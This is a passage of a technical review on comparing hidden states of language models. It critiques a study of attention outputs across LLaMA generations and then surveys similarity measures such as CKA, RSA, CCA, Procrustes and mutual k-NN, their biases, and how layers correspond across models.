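Conversely, attention outputs can point in the same direction at every layer while the stream changes direction. If the stream starts at (1, 0) and attention adds (0, 1) in each of three layers, the cosine between neighbouring attention outputs is always 1, but the stream ends at (1, 3), about 72 degrees from its starting direction.

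LLaMA-3's higher cosines are therefore not evidence of incremental refinement, nor do the negative values in LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 show that the deep layers reorganise the answer. A negative cosine after the projection means that attention in one layer partly cancels what attention in the previous layer added. This could be a real feature of the older models, but its effect depends on how large both additions are relative to the residual stream.

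Cosines of 0.15 to 0.39 are also low for a process of small refinements. They correspond to angles of 81 to 67 degrees, so even LLaMA-3's successive attention outputs are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Cosines between neighbouring layers of the residual stream are usually much closer to 1.

### What the lengths can show

The peak attention outputs of 82.2, 46.5 and 14.6 are not directly comparable, because each model's overall scale is arbitrary even after the output projection. Before the projection, the shape of the magnitude profile would be arbitrary too. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's residual stream vectors were 3.7 times as long as Llama-3-8B's, and the peak attention output in the vision-language study was 3.2 times as long for LLaMA-2 as for LLaMA-3. Much of the gap between the peaks could therefore reflect a general difference in scale unrelated to images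 or these questions.

The shapes of the profiles are more informative. The researchers describe steep growth in the two older models and slow growth in LLaMA-3. Dividing each profile by its own average would show how much of this difference is independent of scale. Measuring attention's contribution relative to the length of the stream would be better still, because an addition of length 82 may change a long stream less than an addition of length 15 changes a short one.

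Horawalavithana and colleagues suggest that "improved normalization strategies" made LLaMA-3's vectors smaller and more stable. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), does not support this, as it mentions no change to normalisation. It describes an architecture close to Llama 2's, with small changes such as grouped-query attention, a larger vocabulary and a mask that stops attention between separate documents, and it credits the better performance mainly to the data and the scale of training. *Introducing Bode* (2024) notes that the first LLaMA already applied RMSNorm before its sublayers.

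The learned gains in the normalisation layers differ between generations, but they make attention's input vectors slightly longer in Llama-3-8B than in Llama-2-7B. If the same holds in the vision-language models, LLaMA-3's shorter output vectors would come from attention itself, for instance from the value and output matrices.

### A preference for yes or no

A simple preference for one answer could produce the negative correlations, which seem to be the best evidence that LLaMA-3 works differently. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) designed the VQA-Scene questions so that a system could not do well by guessing from the wording alone. They asked workers to edit each clip-art scene as little as possible so that the correct answer switched between yes and no. Ten people then answered each question. A system's answer earns a third of a point for each person who gave the same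 answer, up to one point.

This scoring rule inflates the scores for guessing. If seven people answer yes and three answer no, both answers earn the full point. On the balanced test set, always answering "no" scored 63.85 per cent, and the best model without access to the images scored 65.98 per cent. A model given the images as labelled clip-art objects scored 74.65 per cent.

LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 scored below the baseline of always answering "no", and LLaMA-3's 65.6 per cent was about the same as the score of the best model without images. The baselines may be different for the 1,000 questions in the LLaMA study, but these accuracies still only weakly support the researchers' view that LLaMA-3 engages with visual information in a new way, because it isn't clear that any of the three systems made much use of the images.

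Two systems that ignore the images completely can have negatively correlated scores. Suppose that half the correct answers are yes, that each answer is simply right or wrong, and that the systems say yes at random with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The correlation between their scores is then

$$r = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If one system outputs "yes" 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, $r$ is −0.24. The observed values of $r$ were −0.266 and −0.209.

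The 12 example questions in the study fit this explanation. LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 both answered yes to the same ten questions and no to the other two. LLaMA-3 answered yes to only three of those ten and no to everything else. When asked whether a girl is going down a slide, the older models answered yes both for the scene where she is and for the scene where she isn't, while LLaMA-3 answered no both times.

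Marking these 12 answers against the majority of the human answers gives a correlation of −0.24 between LLaMA-3 and the older models. Twelve examples are too few to establish how often each system answers yes across all 1,000 questions, but the researchers could count this from the answers they already have. If the preference is real, the models do differ, but the difference could come from a small shift in the final scores for "yes" and "no", with little change in how the layers process the scene.

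The correlations also don't establish the researchers' claim that LLaMA-3 solves a "largely *different*" set of questions. If each answer were simply right or wrong, accuracies of 61.8 and 65.6 per cent with a correlation of −0.266 would mean that LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-3 were both right on about 34 per cent of the questions, which is more than half of LLaMA-3's correct answers. With no correlation, they would both be right on about 41 per cent.

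The gain in accuracy is uncertain too. Negative correlation makes the difference between two scores vary more from one sample of questions to another. For LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-3, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 2.4 percentage points, so the 3.8-point gain might be due to the choice of questions.

The researchers also suggest that confidence partly explains the different answers, because the older models assign all the probability to one answer while LLaMA-3 divides it between the two. But a model that gives its more probable answer will answer yes whether the probability of yes is 0.73 or 1.0. Lower confidence changes its answer only if the other option becomes more probable.

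LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 were overconfident, since they were certain of every answer and still missed more than a third of the available points. LLaMA-3's average confidence of 0.73 is closer to its accuracy. This alone doesn't show that LLaMA-3 is well calibrated, because it would also have to be right more often when it is more confident.

### Other differences between the three models

The study's table of settings lists the newest model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. It lists the others only as Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 1 (7B), which suggests base models without that training. But the LLaMA-2 model may have been the chat version, because NVIDIA's *Multimodal Language Model Datasets*, part of the guide to this software, tells users to start from that version.

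Instruction training could affect a model's confidence, its preference for yes or no, and its hidden states. Comparing an instruct model with two base models can't separate these effects from differences between model generations. *Weight Patching* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the base and instruct versions of the same Llama model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, so differences in behaviour must come from the further training, not the architecture.

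LLaMA-3's larger vocabulary changes the model's input. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a token covers an average of 3.94 characters of English text with the new vocabulary and 3.17 with Llama 2's. The same question therefore takes about a fifth fewer tokens in LLaMA-3, so attention operates on a different set of vectors.

Llama 3 8B also has a different attention design, in which 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads. *Introducing Bode* describes this sharing as the main architectural change in LLaMA 2, but *Weight Patching* notes that Llama-2-13B does not use it. The smaller 7B version probably doesn't either. Llama 3 8B also has wider MLPs, with 14,336 internal channels compared with 11,008 in the 7B versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2.

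The researchers report one system per generation for each set of questions, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation data. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much the answers or profiles would change with a different random seed. LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 were trained separately and still succeeded on nearly the same questions, which suggests that the answers wouldn't change much. There is less reason to think the same of the profiles, which differ between the two models.

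### Which controls would strengthen the conclusion

The researchers compare average vector lengths, and cosines computed within each model. They don't compare any vector from one model with a vector from another, although the heading of their layer analysis is that internal representations "diverge across LLM generations". Two models could place the same scenes close together and the same scenes far apart despite very different profiles, or organise the scenes in unrelated ways despite identical ones.

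Several additional tests would help to separate the possible explanations.

| Test | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Build systems from both the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B | whether instruction training accounts for the differences |
| Train several systems per generation and keep the image encoder frozen | how much answers and profiles vary between runs |
| Count how often each system says yes, and score scenes in pairs | whether a preference for one answer explains the correlations |
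| Calculate profiles only from questions that all three systems answer alike | whether the profiles differ merely because the answers do |
| Measure relative contributions and cosines in the residual stream | whether LLaMA-3 really changes its representation more gradually |
| Compare distances between the same scenes in each model | whether the models organise the scenes differently |

Scoring in pairs is a particularly strict test because a system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both the original scene and the edited one. Always giving the same answer therefore earns nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models without images scored zero on this test, and the best model with images scored 34.73 per cent.

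All three LLaMA systems did well and badly on nearly the same text questions in Seismic, a set of earthquake questions, with correlations above 0.85. The researchers didn't report layer profiles for that set. If the profiles differed as much as they do on VQA-Scene, it would be hard to argue that such differences cause the models to give different answers.

Even without these controls, the measurements show that the three systems' attention vectors differ in length and in how their directions vary from layer to layer. The answers also show that the systems compute different things from the same images and questions. The clearest case is in Seismic, where the systems had to read an earthquake's latitude and longitude from a map. LLaMA-3 scored 76.5 per cent, while LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 scored zero because they listed nearby cities instead of giving coordinates. The layer profiles don't show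 which part of the network produces this difference.

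## Measures that compare the hidden states of two models

The LLaMA study placed profiles from separate models side by side. A direct comparison starts from two tables of vectors for the same $N$ texts, $X$ from one layer of model A and $Y$ from one layer of model B. Row $i$ of each table is that model's vector for text $i$. The columns don't correspond, and their numbers, $d_A$ for $X$ and $d_B$ for $Y$, can differ.

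Some measures fit a map from one model's table of hidden states to the other's. Others compute how the texts relate to one another within each model, then compare these relations. Unless stated otherwise, the analyst first centres both tables.

### Fitting a map between the models

Linear prediction looks for the matrix $W$ that best turns model B's vectors into model A's. The score is the share of variance that the fit explains:

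$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert X - YW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score depends on which model predicts the other. If model A's vectors contain only the topic of a text, while model B's contain the topic and the language, B can predict A perfectly, but not the reverse. Invertible changes to $Y$ don't affect the score, but stretching one coordinate of $X$ does, because errors in that coordinate then count for more.

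Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two tables alike. It looks for weights $w$ and $v$ that make the combined columns $Xw$ and $Yv$ correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv)$$

Canonical correlation analysis takes a table of hidden states from each model, with one row per text, and finds the most correlated pair of linear combinations of columns, one from each table. It then finds a second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either table leaves the score unchanged, which is too much invariance for comparing residual streams. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure with this invariance cannot tell models apart unless there are more texts than independent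 dimensions.

A variant called SVCCA first finds each table's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. It keeps enough of them to explain, for example, 99 per cent of the variance, then applies CCA. This narrows the tables but discards directions with little variance, even if the model uses them. Massive activations make this problem worse, because if one coordinate accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance, SVCCA could keep a single direction and discard the rest of the hidden state.

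Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, and measures the distance that remains after the best one:

$$d = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$$

The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the solution $Q = VU^\top$. The tables must have the same width, but the analyst can pad the narrower one with zeros. Dividing each table by its Frobenius norm removes differences in overall scale, and the distance then lies between 0 and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Because Procrustes sums squared errors, a few very long vectors can determine the result.

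All these methods can fit noise when there are few texts and many dimensions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, therefore fit the map on one set of texts and score it on another. A high score on new texts shows that one model's vectors predict the other's, but not that the second model could use the translated vectors. Researchers test that separately by stitching the two models together.

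### Comparing relations between texts

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, first computes the distance between every two texts in each model. It then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_S\big(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

$D^A_{ij}$ is the distance between texts $i$ and $j$ in model A, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks of the distances. The score is 1 if both models put all pairs of texts in the same order from nearest to farthest, even if the actual distances differ.

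The transformations that leave RSA unchanged depend on the distance it uses. With Euclidean distance, RSA is invariant to rotation, overall scaling and shifting all vectors by the same amount. Cosine distance is also unaffected by rotation, but a shift changes it. Correlation distance, which Wu and Khosla use, is sensitive to rotation because it subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, and a rotation can change that mean. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe sensitivity to rotation as the main practical difference between RSA and CKA, but this applies only to correlation distance. The effect should be small for most of the language models that Gupta and colleagues measured, because their hidden states have a mean close to zero.

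Linear CKA uses dot products instead of distances. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ be the tables of dot products between all texts. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long vectors:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It is invariant to rotation and overall scale but not to other invertible maps. Kornblith and colleagues showed how it relates to CCA by rewriting it in terms of principal components:

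$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

Here $u^X_i$ is the pattern of the $i$-th component over the texts, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda^X_i$ is proportional to its variance. CCA gives all components the same weight, but CKA weights each match by the product of its variances in the two models. If one shared component has ten times the variance of another in both models, it therefore counts a hundred times as much. This makes CKA insensitive to what the models do in directions with little variance.

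A kernel version of CKA replaces the dot products with another similarity score. The most common is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which gives more weight to texts with nearby hidden states when $\sigma$ is small.

Mutual k-NN compares only each text's nearest neighbours. If $\mathcal N^A_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ texts closest to text $i$ in model A, the score is the average share of neighbours that both models agree on:

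$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{|\mathcal N^A_k(i)\cap\mathcal N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

For unrelated models, each neighbour in A has a probability of $k/(N-1)$ of also being a neighbour in B, so this is the score expected by chance. With 10 neighbours and 2,048 texts, it is 0.005. It doesn't depend on the width of either model.

Mutual k-NN depends only on which texts are neighbours, so it doesn't measure how distant texts are arranged. Wu and Khosla illustrate this with 20 points in five classes. When they moved whole classes without changing their interiors, RSA fell to 0.14, although close neighbours still agreed perfectly. They then kept the classes in place and shuffled the points inside each one. This gave an RSA of 0.93, but agreement among the closest neighbours, measured by a version of RSA restricted to nearby pairs, was −0.16.

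### Four texts in two dimensions

Suppose model A represents four texts as follows. Model B rotates each vector by 90 degrees and triples its length.

| Text about | Model A | Model B | Model B, first coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (3, 1) | (−3, 9) | (−6, 9) |
| Dogs | (3, −1) | (3, 9) | (6, 9) |
| Taxes | (−3, 2) | (−6, −9) | (−12, −9) |
| Pensions | (−3, −2) | (6, −9) | (12, −9) |

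The direct cosine between models A and B is 0 for every text. For cats, the dot product is $3\times(-3)+1\times 9 = 0$. But the distances between texts in B are three times those in A, so the distances have the same order and every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models. Cats are closest to dogs, and taxes are closest to pensions.

When B's first coordinate is doubled, taxes are 19.0 from cats and 24 from pensions, so taxes are now closest to cats. Pensions are now closest to dogs. The next table gives the resulting scores, using Euclidean distance for RSA and scaling both tables to the same norm for Procrustes.

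| Measure | Rotated and tripled | First coordinate also doubled | First coordinate also quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average direct cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear prediction ($R^2$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Mutual k-NN with $k=1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With so few texts, the chance level of mutual k-NN is high, at 1/3, so the score of 0.5 is not impressive.

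Whether the stretched model should count as different depends on where the hidden states are measured. A measure that detects the stretch is preferable for the residual stream. But the model can undo a stretch in the attention outputs before the output projection, so the lower CKA would be misleading there.

Redundant features can have the same effect as stretching. If model B held four copies of its first coordinate, all dot products and distances would be the same as if that coordinate were doubled, and CKA would again be 0.84. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can match exactly in the features that matter for a task but still have a low linear CKA because of unequal scaling, duplicated features or added redundant ones. The paper proposes a "canonical" CKA that removes these differences before computing the score.

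### Outliers

A single text can make two unrelated models look almost identical under linear CKA if its vector is very long in both. Suppose two models independently assign 1,000 texts random vectors spread over 100 dimensions, with an average length of about 1. CKA is then about 0.09. Adding one text whose vector has length 10 in both models raises it to about 0.48, and a length of 30 raises it to about 0.97. At length 30, the text's dot product with itself is 900, compared with about 1 for the others, so this one entry dominates both models' tables of dot products.

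Adding the text would barely change the RSA or mutual k-NN scores. It appears in only 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs that RSA ranks, and it is one of 1,001 texts whose neighbours mutual k-NN compares. The problem could easily arise with last-token vectors. If a few texts end in a full stop or line break where the models have massive activations, those texts could determine the CKA score.

RSA is less reliable when the same few coordinates are large for all texts. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that three coordinates accounted for about two thirds of the average cosine similarity at layer 8 of GPT-2. When the three coordinates with the highest variance at that layer were removed, Euclidean distances computed from the remaining coordinates explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in the original distances. RSA between GPT-2 and another model would therefore mostly reflect those three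 coordinates. Computing it again without them would show whether the remaining coordinates give a similar result.

### How researchers manipulated CKA

CKA became popular because it matched corresponding layers across networks much more accurately than other measures did. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear prediction 45.4 per cent, and the versions of CCA between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent. CKA did not have this advantage in the same paper's test on transformers, where all the measures did better than chance and one form of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA.

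Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that the CKA score is easy to change. They copied a set of vectors, moved some of the copies a distance $c$ in one direction, and proved that as $c$ grows, the CKA between the original set and the copy approaches a fixed value, which is usually low. This holds even if only one vector moves, or if the move keeps two classes just as easy to separate, so that the same linear classifier works on both sets.

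In one of their experiments, two adjacent cubes each contained 10,000 points. Moving the second cube away left all distances within each cube unchanged, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. CKA with an RBF kernel and a very small $\sigma$ was not affected, but that setting was less useful in Kornblith and colleagues' layer test, where it found the right layer 80.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained an image network to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and could make the table show a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The network's accuracy was 85.9 per cent before this training and between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent after it was trained to produce the pictures. In the network whose layers all looked alike, the training had moved the hidden states of some images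 from one class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

High scores can be misleading even when nobody has manipulated them. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the early layers of these networks was high, although their filters were very different. An untrained copy of a model is therefore a useful baseline for measuring how much similarity comes from the architecture and inputs alone.

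Davari and colleagues recommended using several measures, especially for downloaded models whose training is unknown. They did not conclude that researchers should abandon CKA, and noted that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. Later work has mostly followed this advice or corrected particular faults in CKA. For example, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses a corrected CKA for language models and confirms its main results with mutual k-NN.

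### Few texts and many dimensions

The most common fault of CKA needs no outlier. Its score for unrelated models rises as their width grows relative to the number of texts. For random vectors with widths $d_A$ and $d_B$, Murphy and colleagues give the approximation

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d_A d_B}{\sqrt{\big(d_A^2+(N+1)d_A\big)\big(d_B^2+(N+1)d_B\big)}}$$

For 2,048 texts and the widths of Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B (3,584), the formula gives a chance level of 0.65. If both models have a width of 4,096, the chance level is 0.80 with 1,000 texts and 0.29 with 10,000. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random vectors do, so their chance level would be lower, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

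The bias comes from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which hold each text's dot product with itself. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot products between different texts are small compared with the diagonal entries. $K$ and $L$ then look alike because both have large diagonals, even if none of their other entries match.

Debiased CKA removes the diagonals. If $K^\circ$ and $L^\circ$ are the tables with zeros on the diagonal and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, it first computes

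$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(K^\circ L^\circ)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K^\circ\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L^\circ\mathbf 1)}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2}{N-2}\mathbf 1^\top K^\circ L^\circ\mathbf 1\right)$$

The first term multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the other two terms do the centring. The score is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It is close to zero for unrelated models and can be slightly negative.

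Removing the diagonal also deals with the single outlier in the earlier example, because the entry of 900 disappears. It wouldn't help if two texts had very long vectors pointing in the same direction. Their dot product lies off the diagonal and would again push the score towards 1.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare brain recordings of people looking at pictures with image networks shown the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA stayed high, whereas debiased CKA fell to zero. With the correct order, debiased CKA showed a small similarity for fMRI scans and none for magnetic recordings (MEG). Ordinary CKA has the same problem with language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, adding random noise to the vectors or breaking the link between the texts increased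 ordinary CKA.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased score can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned systems if researchers have recorded only some of the neurons, and provides an estimator that also corrects for this. The problem matters more for brains than for language models, because an analyst can read every coordinate of a model's hidden states. It could still affect a study that keeps only a random subset of coordinates to save memory.

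Shuffling also provides a baseline for measures without a debiased version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the following procedure:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the correctly matched texts.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the score again, for example 200 times.
3. Set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

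A CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65 becomes a corrected score of 0.14. In tests on random data with 128 to 4,096 samples and up to 2,048 dimensions, the corrected scores stayed at zero, while the raw scores rose with the number of dimensions. Procrustes similarity had the same kind of bias as CKA. RSA leaves out the diagonal, so its average over all possible shuffles is exactly zero, but shuffling still shows how far a single score can differ from zero by chance.

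If the texts come in groups, such as ten paraphrases of each sentence, shuffling them all freely would make the threshold too low, and the paper recommends restricted shuffles instead. Shuffling also can't detect the outlier problem. It usually assigns the two long vectors to different texts, so the shuffled scores are low and the inflated real score looks highly significant.

### When measures disagree

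In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) applied several measures to 11 language models with about 7 billion parameters. They compared the last token's vector from the final layer, using common-sense questions (Winogrande) and programming tasks (HumanEval). Their four main measures were Procrustes, cosine similarity after alignment, the difference between tables of similarities, and the overlap between nearest neighbours. In this study, rotating the vectors or changing their overall scale did not affect any of the four.

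The measures still disagreed about which models were similar, so having the same invariances does not make two measures interchangeable. On Winogrande, Falcon stood out as different under Procrustes and neighbour overlap, but GPT-J and OPT stood out instead under the other two measures. The average rank correlation between the measures' scores for all pairs of models was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval.

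The choice of texts mattered as much. The scores on the two sets of texts had an average correlation of only 0.34. Measured by Procrustes distance, GPT-J was similar to the other models on Winogrande but not on HumanEval. Some scores were also hard to interpret because they had no clear upper limit. If all pairs of models have about the same Procrustes distance, the models could all be similar or all be different.

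### Tests with known answers

Disagreement between measures doesn't show which one is right. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests 24 measures on cases where there is an independent reason to call two models similar or different. One kind of ground truth is based on the models' predictions, since models that give different outputs should have different hidden states. The other is based on how the researchers trained the models, since models trained in the same way should be more alike than models trained differently.

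The six tests cover image networks, graph networks and language models. The language models were BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, which the researchers trained further to judge the sentiment of film reviews or the logical relation between two sentences. For BERT, they could start from 25 versions that differed in random seed. Five of the tests use the final hidden layer, and the sixth compares layers within one model.

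The table shows results for BERT on film reviews. The first two rows are correlations with differences in behaviour. The next three show how well each measure separates groups of models, where 1 is perfect. The last is a correlation with the distance between layers. Neighbour overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is similar to mutual k-NN but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

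| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | SVCCA | Linear prediction | Neighbour overlap | Best of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.38 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Training on randomised labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
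| Training on altered texts | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

No measure was best on every kind of test. CKA had the best median rank over all the language tests, but it ranked eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. It led in language because it was seldom among the worst, and even for BERT on film reviews it didn't come first in any of the six tests. Most measures reflected how far apart two layers were, but they were poor at distinguishing which of two similarly trained models was more accurate or had learned to rely on a shortcut.

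How the vectors are prepared can matter as much as which measure is used. Procrustes scored 0.49 at detecting randomised labels when both tables were scaled to the same norm, and 0.86 when the vectors kept their overall length. Overall scale is arbitrary in principle, but it can carry information about training when the models share an architecture and procedure. It would be of little use for comparing Llama with Gemma.

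The benchmark has limits for studying model families because its ground truths concern models of the same architecture that differ in their seed or training data, and all were trained for classification. Klabunde and colleagues also point out that two models with identical behaviour could work differently inside, in which case a measure that correctly reports a difference would lose points. As a first choice for language models, they recommend CKA or distance correlation, which compares tables of distances instead of dot products.

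### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should depend on the question being asked. Because the measures miss different things, it is worth reporting at least one that uses all pairs of texts and one that uses only each text's nearest neighbours, and repeating both without the largest coordinates and longest vectors.

| Question | Suitable measure | Necessary check |
|---|---|---|
| Do both models place the same texts close together? | mutual k-NN | compare with $k/(N-1)$ and try several values of $k$ |
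| Do they arrange the whole set of texts alike? | RSA or debiased CKA | shuffle the texts and look for outliers |
| Do they differ only by a rotation and a change of scale? | Procrustes on tables with equal norms | fit the rotation on some texts and test it on others |
| Does one model's hidden state contain what the other's does? | linear prediction | use new texts and predict in both directions |
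| Are two sets of attention-head outputs equivalent before the output projection? | CCA, head by head | use many more texts than dimensions |

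## Which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another

An affinity matrix scores the similarity of every layer of one model to every layer of another. If the layers correspond, the high scores form a pattern in the matrix.

| Pattern of high scores | What it means |
|---|---|
| Straight diagonal band | each layer best matches the layer at the same relative depth |
| Curved band | the order is the same, but one model has more layers for some stages |
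| Band shifted to one side | one model reaches similar hidden states earlier than the other |
| Uniform block | every layer in the block matches every other about equally well, so the scores can't pair them up |

Neighbouring layers of a residual stream are usually very similar, so even an exact correspondence appears as a band several layers wide. A uniform block may mean that the hidden states barely change across those layers, or that one very large coordinate dominates the measure, as in LLaDA-8B.

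*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) has a clear example of a shifted band. It describes Engram, a module that lets a model look up stored patterns instead of assembling them in its early layers. Measured by CKA, layer 5 of the model with Engram was most similar to about layer 12 of a baseline model without it.

### A common order of layers in 24 models

The broadest evidence for a diagonal comes from Wolfram and Schein, who compared 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. They then scored the similarity between layers using mutual k-NN with ten neighbours.

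The paper's opening example advertises a training series for ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven neighbours for this text, including a court report, a quiz about a baking show and an article about Donald Trump, which have no obvious connection to climbing. Many of the seven end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so both layers may be responding to that.

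Layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B has ten completely different neighbours for this text, and it shares six of them with layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B. Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature that connects these neighbours. This matters because we could learn little about depth from the agreement if all layers responded to the same superficial feature.

The paper makes two claims from the full set of affinity matrices. Layers at different depths of one model tend to give the texts different nearest neighbours, and layers at corresponding depths of different models tend to give them similar ones. If the neighbours never changed with depth, two models could agree at every pair of layers, and their agreement at corresponding depths would be unremarkable. Together, the claims mean that the models go through a similar sequence of arrangements of the texts.

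The agreement was about as high in the middle layers as in the early and late ones. Changing the number of neighbours changed the scores, but the diagonal remained even with only one neighbour. The diagonal also doesn't depend on attention, because the set includes Falcon Mamba, a state-space model that uses a fixed-size running summary instead of attention to carry information between tokens.

### Stretching and squeezing

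Corresponding layers are not always at proportional depths. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers match almost one to one, while a long stretch of middle layers in the larger model matches only a few in the smaller one. The late layers are all fairly similar to one another, so the diagonal is less distinct there.

Wolfram and Schein report this as a general pattern for models of very different sizes, in which the first 15 to 20 layers usually correspond one to one. They suggest that every model needs these layers to parse its input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress. This explanation is a conjecture, because nearest neighbours don't show what a layer computes.

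Matching layers by relative depth can pair the wrong layers. If layer 15 of Mistral-7B corresponds to layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B, their relative depths are 0.47 and 0.19. Matching by relative depth would instead pair Mistral's layer 15 with about Llama's layer 38. The error would be much smaller for models with similar numbers of layers.

### Testing the diagonal

For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score near the diagonal of the table with the average elsewhere. The cells of the table are not independent, because all cells in a row involve the same layer and neighbouring layers share most of their content. This violates an assumption of the ordinary t-test.

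They therefore used a block bootstrap, which cuts the affinity matrix into overlapping 5-by-5 blocks, draws blocks at random and assembles them into a new matrix of the same size. This preserves the similarity between nearby cells but scrambles the overall pattern. The p-value is the share of 100,000 scrambled matrices in which the diagonal stands out at least as much as in the real one.

The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 by 10. For most pairs, none of the scrambled tables had a difference as large as the real one. The claim is that all 276 pairs have a diagonal, so it depends on the weakest pair, and testing many pairs doesn't make it more likely to appear true by luck.

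However, the test uses a generous definition of "near the diagonal". In a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $n \ge m$, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ counts as near if

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

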